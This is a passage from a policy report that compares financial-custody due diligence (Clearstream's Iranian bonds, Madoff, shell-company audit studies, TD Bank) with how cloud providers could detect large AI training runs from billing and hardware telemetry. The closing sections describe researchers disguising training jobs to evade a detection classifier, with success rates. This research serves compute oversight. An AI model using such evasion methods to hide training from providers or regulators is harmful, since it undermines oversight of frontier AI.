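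The subcustodian can still see which securities arrive in an omnibus account, how long they remain, and whether they move against payment. But it cannot determine from its own records which client was responsible. If 599 clients behave normally and one is laundering money, the totals may look normal, especially if that client is small.

Brown Brothers Harriman, a US bank and custodian, had this problem with foreign banks that traded for unnamed customers. In February 2014 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US securities brokers, fined the bank $8 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering programme. The bank had handled at least six billion "penny stocks", very cheap shares that fraudsters often use to manipulate prices. Many of the sellers were undisclosed customers of banks in countries with strong bank secrecy. Even without the sellers' names,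 Brown Brothers Harriman could see the volume of penny stocks and ask the foreign banks about it.

### Iran's bonds at Clearstream

The best-known sanctions case about an omnibus account began with a customer that the intermediary knew well. Clearstream Banking, a Luxembourg subsidiary of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, holds securities for its customers and settles their trades. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit put Clearstream's holdings at about €14 trillion in *Peterson v. Bank Markazi* (2024). Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, was a customer from 1994 until 2008 and kept dollar bonds there.

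By late 2007, Iran's account included interests in 26 corporate and government bonds, with a face value of $2.813 billion, recorded at central securities depositories in the United States. Clearstream held these interests at a financial institution in New York through an omnibus account, which pooled clients' holdings. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, explains in *Enforcement Information for January 23, 2014* (2014) that this pooling prevented the New York institution from seeing Iran's interest.

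US sanctions prohibited supplying services from the United States to Iran's government, directly or indirectly. Holding securities in New York was such a service. Iran had no account at the New York institution, but Clearstream passed the benefit of its own account on to Iran. OFAC therefore considered Clearstream to have exported a US service, even though it was a Luxembourg company serving a foreign customer.

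Clearstream's board decided in October 2007 to close its Iranian accounts. In December, Clearstream told OFAC of the decision and said its Iranian customers were struggling to sell their interests or find another custodian. Between 7 and 29 February 2008, on Iran's instructions, Clearstream moved the 26 interests to an account held by an Italian bank, which the Second Circuit identifies as Banca UBAE. The bank had kept an account for its own assets at Clearstream since the 1970s, but the Iranian bonds went into a separate account for customers' assets that it had opened only in January 2008.

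The bonds moved "free of payment", meaning Clearstream's system recorded no money in return. Such transfers are ordinary when, for example, a client changes custodian. But if the European bank had bought $2.8 billion of bonds, one would expect some evidence of payment. The bank was holding them for Iran. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* describes Iran's interest as "buried one layer deeper in the custodian chain", since the bonds had not left New York and Clearstream was still providing the service.

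Before the transfers, Iran held its bonds through Clearstream, the New York institution and the US depositories. The transfers changed only Clearstream's books, and Iran still held the bonds through the same chain, with the Italian bank added between Iran and Clearstream.

The New York institution could not see Iran in its records at any stage. Clearstream knew about Iran before February 2008 because Iran was its direct customer. It told staff to check the transfer instructions for explicit references to an Iranian beneficiary. That was a weak check, because anyone trying to conceal the owner would be unlikely to name it there. OFAC found that Clearstream took no other steps to determine whether Iran was keeping the bonds.

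Some of its staff had better information. On 10 March 2008 an employee told a member of executive management about asking Iran's central bank to move more securities to what was probably the same account. The central bank had declined because it did not want more "credit exposure". It would have had no such exposure if it had given up ownership of the bonds. OFAC concluded from this and other documents that several employees, including a supervisor and a senior executive, knew or should have known that Iran still owned them.

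The case therefore gives limited support to requiring every intermediary to identify everyone further down the chain. Clearstream already knew the customer's name and had seen an unusual transfer and a new account for third-party assets. It needed to ask the Italian bank whose bonds the new account would hold. The New York institution would have needed far more information from Clearstream to reach the same conclusion.

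### The price of the transfer

In a settlement OFAC announced on 23 January 2014, Clearstream agreed to pay $151.902 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement penalised only Clearstream. OFAC didn't give the New York institution's ignorance as a reason for leaving it out, so it would be risky to treat the case as a ruling that subcustodians have no responsibility for the clients they serve indirectly.

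The starting point for the penalty was much higher. OFAC classed the conduct as reckless and the case as egregious, and noted that Clearstream had not voluntarily disclosed the apparent violations. Under the sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty could be twice the value of a transaction, which gives:

2 × $2.813 billion = $5.626 billion

The final payment was about 2.7% of this. According to Global Custodian, OFAC initially indicated a penalty of roughly $340 million, then offered to settle for $168.8 million less a 10% discount. OFAC gave Clearstream credit for improving its controls, cooperating with the investigation and having had no OFAC enforcement action in the preceding five years. Associated Press' *Clearstream Banking paying $152M in US settlement* (2014) quotes a Clearstream statement calling the result "a severe penalty".

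Clearstream also changed how it used omnibus accounts. Customers had to disclose their relationships with sanctioned people or countries, and certify that they would not use their accounts to break sanctions, even indirectly. It limited which customers could have omnibus accounts according to their risk. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Department Reaches Landmark $152 Million Settlement with Clearstream Banking, S.A*, OFAC encouraged other custodians to adopt measures of the same kind:

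- explain their sanctions obligations to customers and obtain written agreement not to use accounts in ways that could breach them;
- use questionnaires and certifications to find customers that deal with sanctioned countries or people;
- restrict products such as omnibus accounts for high-risk customers, or check those customers more closely;
- understand the nature and purpose of accounts holding other people's assets, and require information about those people where necessary;
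- watch for unexplained changes in the value, volume or type of assets.

These were recommendations to the industry rather than a new law. The fourth comes closest to a look-through, which is a duty to find out who is behind the direct customer. But OFAC did not ask custodians to list everyone with an interest in every account.

Sanctions law is stricter than the rules on correspondent banking. A bank can vet a respondent as FATF recommends and still provide a prohibited service to one of the respondent's customers. OFAC can hold the bank civilly liable without proving that it knew, although its knowledge and the quality of its controls affect the penalty. Custodians may therefore seek more information than FATF's Recommendation 13 requires, particularly when the assets are in dollars or in the United States.

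Clearstream's trouble with the bonds continued after 2014. It had frozen the Italian bank's account in 2008 after learning of OFAC's allegations, and collected later bond payments in a separate blocked account. From July 2008 to October 2012, it received 62 payments totalling $1.68 billion. Survivors of the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut and victims' families want that money to satisfy judgments against Iran. In a related 2016 ruling, the Supreme Court allowed creditors to take $1.75 billion from a New York account, according to the Congressional Research Service.

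In 2024, the Second Circuit overturned an order for the Luxembourg money, finding that the lower court should have applied state law to decide who owned it. Deutsche Börse disclosed on 1 April 2026 that a US court had again ruled for the creditors, on at least $1.7 billion, and that Clearstream was considering an appeal (*US-Gericht erlässt Entscheidung zugunsten Klägergruppe*, 2026). Bank Markazi has been suing Clearstream in Luxembourg since 2018 for assets that include the same money. Freezing an account can stop a suspect transfer, but the custodian may then be left for years with assets that two parties claim.

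### The custody industry's own rules

Deutsche Börse's competitors used the same kinds of accounts as Clearstream and Brown Brothers Harriman, so they had reason to worry about the penalties those two firms received. Standard Chartered's *Strengthening Securities Services* (2019) explains that financial crime policy had traditionally concentrated on cash and trade, and that guidance for securities firms was limited and out of date. The International Securities Services Association (ISSA), a trade body for custodians and related firms, began drafting its own standards.

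According to Staehli's *Financial crime compliance in securities custody and settlement* (2017), ISSA issued 17 Financial Crime Compliance Principles in August 2015. They concern accounts in cross-border custody chains. ISSA revised them in 2017 and added explanatory notes in 2019. UBS's *Transparency across the whole custody chain* presents the effort as self-regulation, with the industry acting before regulators did.

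The main addition was a chain of contractual duties. A custodian asks an account holder to commit to the standards and to apply them to its own clients. Clients that are themselves intermediaries are supposed to do the same. Each firm deals with its direct customer, but the duties extend indirectly towards the end client. The arrangement depends on each firm applying the standards, and a custodian cannot tell from a signature whether the account holder is checking its clients.

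ISSA therefore publishes a questionnaire with the principles. Firms that provide custody, settlement, fund distribution or similar services complete it when they have, or want to open, an account with a custodian for their own or their clients' assets. HSBC publishes a completed copy. The custodian can compare the answers with later activity in the account, and has a reason to end the relationship if the answers prove false. ISSA cautions that such documents are reference points, not legal advice.

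*Financial crime compliance principles in the securities custody business* emphasises that the principles also cover assets a client already holds, not only new transactions. This matters more in custody than in payments, because a bond can stay in an account for twenty years while its owner comes under new control or sanctions. Software that checks only incoming instructions might never examine the bond again, even though the custodian keeps collecting interest on it and serving its owner.

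ISSA acknowledged that more monitoring could slow settlement unless firms adopted common standards. If every custodian asks different questions, an intermediary with thirty custodians has to answer thirty questionnaires. A common form reduces that work, but it can also encourage firms to stop inquiring once the form is complete.

### JPMorgan's unreported suspicions

Another settlement from January 2014 concerned information that JPMorgan already had. The bank and its predecessors had provided Bernard Madoff's firm with its main bank account since 1986, and Madoff used it for the money that investors believed he was putting into securities. Unlike HSBC in the Herald case, JPMorgan was handling Madoff's cash rather than acting as custodian for a fund that invested with him.

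JPMorgan also had its own money in funds linked to Madoff. According to the statement of facts that it accepted in its agreement with the US Attorney in Manhattan, staff in London investigated these funds in 2008 and could not adequately explain his returns. That October the bank reported to the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency that the returns appeared too good to be true. It also withdrew most of its own investment.

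Madoff's bank did not file a suspicious activity report in the United States, where his firm and its account were, until after his arrest in December 2008. The bank had not ensured that information from its overseas offices and other business lines reached the US staff responsible for anti-money-laundering reports. Another bank had noticed unusual circular payments involving Madoff in the 1990s, reported them and closed his account.

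JPMorgan's monitoring software flagged Madoff's US account in 2007 and 2008. Investigators closed the alerts after concluding that the payments were consistent with the account's past activity. That conclusion may well have been correct, but a fraud that lasts for years produces a long history of similar payments, so a profile based only on that history could make the fraud look normal. Colleagues examining the investment returns had the information that might have changed the assessment.

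On 7 January 2014, JPMorgan agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion to compensate Madoff's victims. The US Attorney charged the bank with failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and failing to file a suspicious activity report, but deferred prosecution for two years provided it met the terms of the agreement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed a separate $350 million penalty.

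JPMorgan could have reported Madoff to the US authorities without proving that he was running a Ponzi scheme or knowing the names of all his victims. A reliable way of passing suspicions from its London office to the staff who reported to FinCEN would have helped more than a duty to gather more information at account opening.

### Asking questions down a chain

Limiting what each intermediary must know makes more sense when another supervised firm can answer the remaining questions. FATF can excuse a correspondent bank from vetting each of a respondent bank's customers because the respondent has its own duty to vet them. This assumes that the respondent has checked its customers and can produce the information. Recommendation 13 forbids the relationship altogether if the respondent is a shell bank, which has no physical presence and no effective supervision.

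Suppose a Tokyo subcustodian sees 4 million shares in a tiny company enter a Canadian custodian's omnibus account free of payment and leave three days later. The movement looks odd because the subcustodian knows from earlier vetting that the custodian mainly serves pension funds. Their contract requires the custodian to answer reasonable questions about clients' assets, so the subcustodian asks for an explanation, and the custodian traces the shares in its own books to one fund.

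The fund might produce documents showing an ordinary transfer between accounts. If it refuses, the custodian may have to report its suspicions to the Canadian authorities, and the Tokyo bank may have to report separately in Japan. The Tokyo bank needed a vetted intermediary, terms that allowed it to ask for information, some idea of normal activity, and an authority to which it could report suspicions, but it did not have to identify every pension saver or inspect every trade.

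Each part depends on the others. A contract gives the Tokyo bank little protection if the custodian never kept proper records. Nobody can resolve the alerts that monitoring produces if the custodian will not answer questions, and an unresolved suspicion is of limited use to the public if the bank never reports it. Financial intelligence units can also combine reports from firms that see different parts of the same activity, which confidentiality rules may prevent the firms from doing themselves. It is harder to establish how much crime this system catches than how it is supposed to work.

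## How well does customer vetting work in finance?

Firms apply the vetting rules unevenly and at high cost, and vetting has demonstrably stopped few crimes. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who posed as suspicious customers and counted how many firms asked who they were. Government figures show what investigators do with banks' reports, but nobody can count the criminals whom vetting deterred.

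### Posing as a suspicious customer

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most shell companies are legal, but one with an untraceable owner is useful for hiding money. Firms called corporate service providers set up shell companies, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standard requires that authorities be able to find the person behind a company, which in practice means the provider must have asked for identification.

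In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers that set up companies for clients ask for proof of identity. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They assigned the versions of the email at random, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording.

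In the control version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little perceived corruption or terrorism, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality, and others mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them.

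A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the providers' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. The other replies were split almost evenly between full compliance and refusal, according to a later breakdown in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). Only about a quarter of all replies therefore asked for the right documents.

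The results below are for the international sample, which included only a few US firms.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
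| Extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

The terrorism version made providers more cautious, but not enough to be much of an obstacle. On average, the apparent terrorist financier would have had to email 18.5 providers to find one offering a company without any identification, compared with 11.5 for the control customer and 11.3 for the corrupt-looking customer.

Findley and colleagues also criticise providers for asking the corrupt-looking customer for certified ID less often than the control customer. Most of that difference came from providers that never replied. Among those that did, 34% asked the control customer for certified ID and 33% asked the corrupt-looking one. Still, these figures show no sign of the closer checks that riskier customers are supposed to get.

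It is hard to tell why a firm didn't reply. When the researchers sent a harmless question to the international firms that had ignored them, 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Risk probably explains some of it, because the researchers assigned the versions of their inquiry at random, and the terrorism version went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the control.

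The offer of extra money reduced requests for certified ID by less than five percentage points, too little to justify the report's description of a precipitous fall. It did not make providers more likely to waive identification altogether. Mentioning FATF's rules, with or without mentioning penalties, did not significantly change how many waived it. In a separate US sample, however, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, reduced the share asking for no ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. FATF has no power to prosecute an incorporation agent in Nevada, but the tax agency can take enforcement action against one.

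Providers in tax havens vetted customers best. A customer would have had to approach about 25 of them to get an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. The United States did not license or regulate these providers at the time, so many American firms that fell short of the international standard may have broken no law. The experiment also ended once a provider offered a company, and some providers might have asked more questions before completing the sale.

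### Ten years later, and at the banks

Findley and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. The share of emails leading to an offer without ID had risen from 8.7% to 10%, while requests for certified ID had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6% and refusals had risen from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the changes may be partly due to sampling. The results don't support the idea that stricter rules had improved practice.

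One reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners. In general, companies declared their own owners and registrars did not check the information. The British register, for example, listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

Laws seem to matter somewhat. Across the jurisdictions with enough replies, how strict the law was in 2010 accounted for about 17% of the variation in providers' compliance. This is a correlation, and countries that pass strict laws may also be better at enforcing them.

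Banks have more staff and stricter supervision than incorporation agents, so one might expect them to vet customers better. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up about a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, asking to open corporate accounts. Companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption risk, and a trust and a planned company in Pakistan signalled terrorism risk. The companies' stated revenues varied from $500,000 to $30 million.

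The banks barely distinguished between risky and safe customers, or between small and large ones. *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* calls banks "moderately responsive to risk" but describes the effects as small. This is milder than the study's 2021 draft, which called banks remarkably insensitive. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an account of that draft by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, adds that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport would apparently have been enough.

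Their explanation is that staff at large organisations follow a standard procedure when they answer emails and have little room to decide that one company deserves harder questions than another. FATF's leaders have made similar complaints. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and often amounted to ticking boxes.

The bank experiment tested how banks first replied to an unsolicited email. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) reported in *Behavioral Institutionalism* that about three-quarters of the banks had ignored even an innocuous inquiry beforehand. The results do not show whether banks would have investigated the risky companies more closely before opening an account, or noticed odd payments afterwards.

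### What investigators do with the reports

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which firms must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious.

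FinCEN does not publish the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators follow up. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks and reported that law enforcement had contacted the median bank about some 4% of its reports. That figure is old, and the group was campaigning for lighter reporting duties. The figure also leaves out reports that investigators read in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

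FinCEN's figures start from the investigations instead. Of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal division opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates the total number of investigations at 2,631 from earlier years. On that estimate:

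2,631 × 11.7% ≈ 308 investigations began with a report of any kind

308 × 89.3% ≈ 275 began with a suspicious activity report

Anthony's 275 is therefore the count for suspicious activity reports alone, although he gives it as the count for all reports. The correction barely weakens his point that very few of this agency's cases started from the 28.7 million reports. But these cases come from only one agency, and 464 agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool.

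Reports are much more common in cases already under way. The tax investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, and in 88.6% of newly opened cases the main suspect had at least one report on file. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to reports ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for organised drug crime. A link does not prove that a report helped, because a restaurant owner under investigation who deposits cash every week will have a long file that may have nothing to do with the crime.

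Anthony argues that if reports mainly help after investigators have found a suspect, investigators could get a warrant for the bank's records instead. This is a serious objection to automatic reporting, but a weaker one to identifying customers and keeping records. A warrant can't produce an account's ownership details if the bank never collected them. Investigators also need to know which bank to approach. In 2025 FinCEN circulated the names of 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive matches. Those matches depended on banks having recorded who their customers were.

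Cash transaction reports are the easiest to criticise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the roughly 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). That figure probably understates use, since some agencies search copies of the data in their own systems, which accounted for about 96% of all searches in 2025. The GAO also calculated that raising the reporting threshold, set in 1972, in line with inflation, to $72,880 by 2023, would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year.

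### Money intercepted and money spent

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of the system's overall effect. He estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than 100 times the criminal funds recovered.

Both amounts used to calculate the 0.1% are uncertain, because criminal income is hidden and governments record seizures inconsistently. Still, if criminal income were half what Pol assumed, the share would be less than 0.2%. A better criticism is that recovered money is an incomplete measure of success. If a drug trafficker spends a year's profit on couriers and front companies to avoid a bank's questions, the rules have cost him money without producing a seizure. Pol's estimate omits this deterrence, as do nearly all other available figures.

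Stolen money is sometimes intercepted directly, usually when somebody reports the theft quickly. Through a FinCEN programme for victims of online fraud, authorities abroad froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million reported in 2025, and $95.5 million went back to victims. But the programme relies on victims noticing and reporting their losses, whereas customer vetting is supposed to catch crimes that nobody has reported.

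Anthony puts the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year, roughly 200 times FinCEN's $300 million budget. The figure comes from a study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and benefits if banks think compliance is a large task. Even if the true cost were half as high, private firms and their customers would be paying nearly all of it.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

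A bank can also collect the right documents when it opens an account and then fail to monitor the account. TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to launder money. According to the Justice Department, its automatic monitoring did not cover 92% of transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion. The bank had excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most US payroll and bill payments.

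Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Even if all of that had passed through the unmonitored channels, it would have been less than 0.004% of their volume, so better software would still have had to pick it out from the other transactions.

The 92% figure describes a bank that prosecutors charged because its controls were so poor, so it shouldn't be applied to banks in general. But TD was one of the largest banks in the country, and supervisors had examined it throughout those years. FinCEN's penalty against TD made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion in civil penalties it imposed in fiscal 2025.

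### The customers banks drop

Vetting can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong, because a bank may find it cheaper to drop them than to check them. The best data on this come from correspondent banking. In a 2020 article for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice, von Peter and Boar found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew.

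Nobody has established how much compliance costs contributed to that decline. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance, as one would expect if they were avoiding compliance risk. But many of those countries also have small markets, and the effects of compliance costs are hard to separate from those of low profits. A $50,000 annual check may wipe out the profit on a small respondent bank but be trivial for a large one.

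### Millions of accounts or a few large customers

Much of this evidence comes from firms with enormous numbers of customers, while only a few customers can afford frontier compute. The ten firms that filed the most suspicious activity reports accounted for about 45% of the 2024 total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. That averages roughly 580 reports per firm per day, which helps explain why their staff rely on scripts.

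Suppose a bank has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers, and its software catches 99% of launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 launderers and about 100,000 innocent customers, so more than 99% of its alerts will be false. A cloud provider with 200 large customers and an equally accurate test would have about two false alarms, and an experienced employee could spend a week on each. Unused reports would therefore be a smaller problem for the provider than for the bank, and so, probably, would much of the box-ticking.

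But the provider would have trouble building such a test. Banks can learn from decades of money-laundering convictions, but there is no comparable record of customers who trained dangerous models on rented chips. Each provider's failure would also be more serious. TD Bank is one of thousands of US banks, whereas a few companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so one careless provider could leave a large part of the market unmonitored.

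The finding that banks ignored customer size may not apply to cloud providers either. The largest company in the experiment claimed $30 million in revenue, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon or Google. A provider might be more hesitant to ask awkward questions of a customer that large.

The shell-company results don't depend on the number of customers. Someone who wants to hide from a cloud provider needs only one shell company, and in the latest round it took about ten emails on average to find a firm that would sell one without ID.

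## What can a cloud provider learn about a training run without reading customer data?

A cloud provider can count the chips a customer uses, time the rental and measure the electricity without opening the customer's files. It can do this even if the customer hides behind a shell company, because the software still runs on the provider's machines. These records are good evidence of how large a training run is and fairly good evidence that the job is training at all, but they contain almost no information about what the finished model will do.

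### The records a provider already keeps

To find out what providers collect, Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and read published privacy policies. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, billing addresses, card and bank details, internet addresses, login times | Yes, for billing | Yes, much of it |
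| Rental | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, data traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | By altering the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Chip | How busy the processor cores and memory are | Some providers do | By altering the job, probably at some cost in speed |
| Content | Code, training data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

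Rental records are the provider's most reliable evidence because it makes them itself. A customer can give a false billing address, but it can't run a job on 20,000 of the provider's chips while appearing to rent only 2,000. The network layout also helps the provider work out which machines could be part of the same training run. In an ordinary run, the chips exchange results after every step, so machines without a fast connection between them are unlikely to be working together.

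Providers deliberately avoid reading customer data. Their terms generally let them access it only with the customer's permission, when needed to keep the service working, or when legally required. A developer might also refuse to rent from a provider that routinely read its code and data.

### Estimating the size of a run

A provider can estimate total compute from these records with a short formula, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out for auditors:

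FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that it achieves in practice. Chips lose much of that performance while waiting for data or for each other.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a useful test case because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report runs above that size, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At an H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the run would need:

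10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

Spread over 20,000 chips, that is about 3,500 hours each, or a little under five months.

The estimate depends heavily on utilisation, since the same run would take about 93 million chip-hours at 30% and about 56 million at 50%. It also depends on the numerical precision the customer used, which the invoice does not show. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

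Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate of compute use, which multiplies the rented capacity by the hours and an assumed utilisation, from an empirical one, which uses hardware measurements such as instruction counts, memory traffic or power draw. Power draw, however, does not rise in proportion to the work done. The "utilisation" on a chip's standard counter also differs from the utilisation assumed in the theoretical estimate. The counter measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, so it can read 100% while the chip runs at less than half its peak rate of operations.

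Both estimates cover everything the customer ran, so they give an upper limit for any single job. A customer that used 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained one large model or fifty smaller ones, or spent two years answering chatbot requests. The upper limit is still enough to rule out most customers. For example, a customer that rented 500 chips for a month used about 0.5% of the chip-hours that the run requires.

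### Capacity limits and total limits

A rule could limit a customer's capacity, meaning how many operations a second its chips can perform, or it could limit the total number of operations over time. Suppose a capacity limit of 758 H100s. That corresponds to a threshold of 12,000,000 in US export rules, which add up chips' total processing performance (TPP). At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP:

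70 million chip-hours ÷ 758 chips ≈ 92,000 hours ≈ 10.5 years

The two kinds of limit therefore catch different customers.

| Customer | Total compute | Above 758 H100s? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for a year | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| 5,000 H100s for a month | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 20,000 H100s for five months | 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| 700 H100s for twelve years | 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes |

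Hardly any customer would wait twelve years for a model, so one that wants 10²⁶ FLOP from a single provider within a reasonable time will exceed the capacity limit on the first day. A weather service that needs 5,000 chips for a month will exceed it too, though its work is unrelated to AI. The weather service would stay under a limit on total compute, but the customer with 20,000 chips would cross that limit only when its run was nearly finished, leaving the provider little time to ask about it.

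Heim and colleagues recommend tracking both a customer's total compute use and its rate of use. A customer might train a model partway with one provider and continue with another, staying below the limit on total use at each, but its rate of use would still be unusually high at both.

Progress in algorithms weakens both kinds of limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The customer with 758 H100s could then train it in under five months.

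### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from technical signals whether a job is AI training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues would apply it only to the largest jobs. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, so a provider could leave nearly all jobs unclassified.

A large training run keeps its chips under a fairly constant load. The chips exchange data in patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the model among them, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. The load of a chatbot service, by contrast, rises and falls with the number of users, and their questions and the answers continually pass between the cluster and the internet.

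Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first list the few hardware configurations it sells that could support a frontier run. The provider would then run or simulate known jobs on each one to collect labelled examples, and use those examples to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who wanted one of these configurations would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with the signals and follow up any mismatch, much as a custodian compares an account's activity with the purpose the client gave when opening it.

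The evidence in 2024 was encouraging but came from easy conditions. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial providers would do as well. Most such studies used examples that the researchers had generated themselves, on a few kinds of hardware with standard software. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

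Many customers rent AI chips to train models, so training alone is no cause for suspicion. A classifier that distinguishes training from inference is useful mainly for checking what a customer has declared, or for estimating how much of the customer's total compute could have gone into one model. Some jobs are hard to classify because they involve both. In reinforcement learning, a single job alternates between inference, in which the model generates many answers, and training, in which the developer's software adjusts the model towards the better ones.

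### Customers who disguise their jobs

The early classifiers had only to recognise jobs that nobody was trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier against deliberate disguise. They used nine readings that Nvidia's chips supply as standard, taken once a second:

- how busy the processor and its memory are, and how much memory the job occupies;
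- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the rates at which data flows to and from the host computer.

These readings contain no code, model parameters or training data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. An earlier method relied on a debugging tool that made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

Rahman and Tajdari ran jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres, in machines with up to eight chips. They recorded 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included language models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

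Their classifier was a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each sort a sample by a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. It classified half-minute stretches of readings with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of the training and wrongly labelling 3.06% of the other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth whose data they had withheld, it was at least 99.4% accurate.

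In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new ways to hide training, measured how well these worked and retrained the classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family at a time out of its training data and tested it on that family.

The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, excluding those from attackers with inside knowledge. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, the kind that matters for large models. Its detection rate fell below 90% for five of the 20 families.

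In the final round, the attackers could study how the classifier worked internally, and some of their disguises then escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the others. So a provider would have good reason to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often, although a regulator might reasonably want to inspect a tool that can put customers under suspicion.

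Rahman and Tajdari think defenders have a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. A customer can spread out or reduce this computation, but can't eliminate it. The argument holds for each token, but a provider doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed, so high electricity use could come from training or from a popular chatbot.

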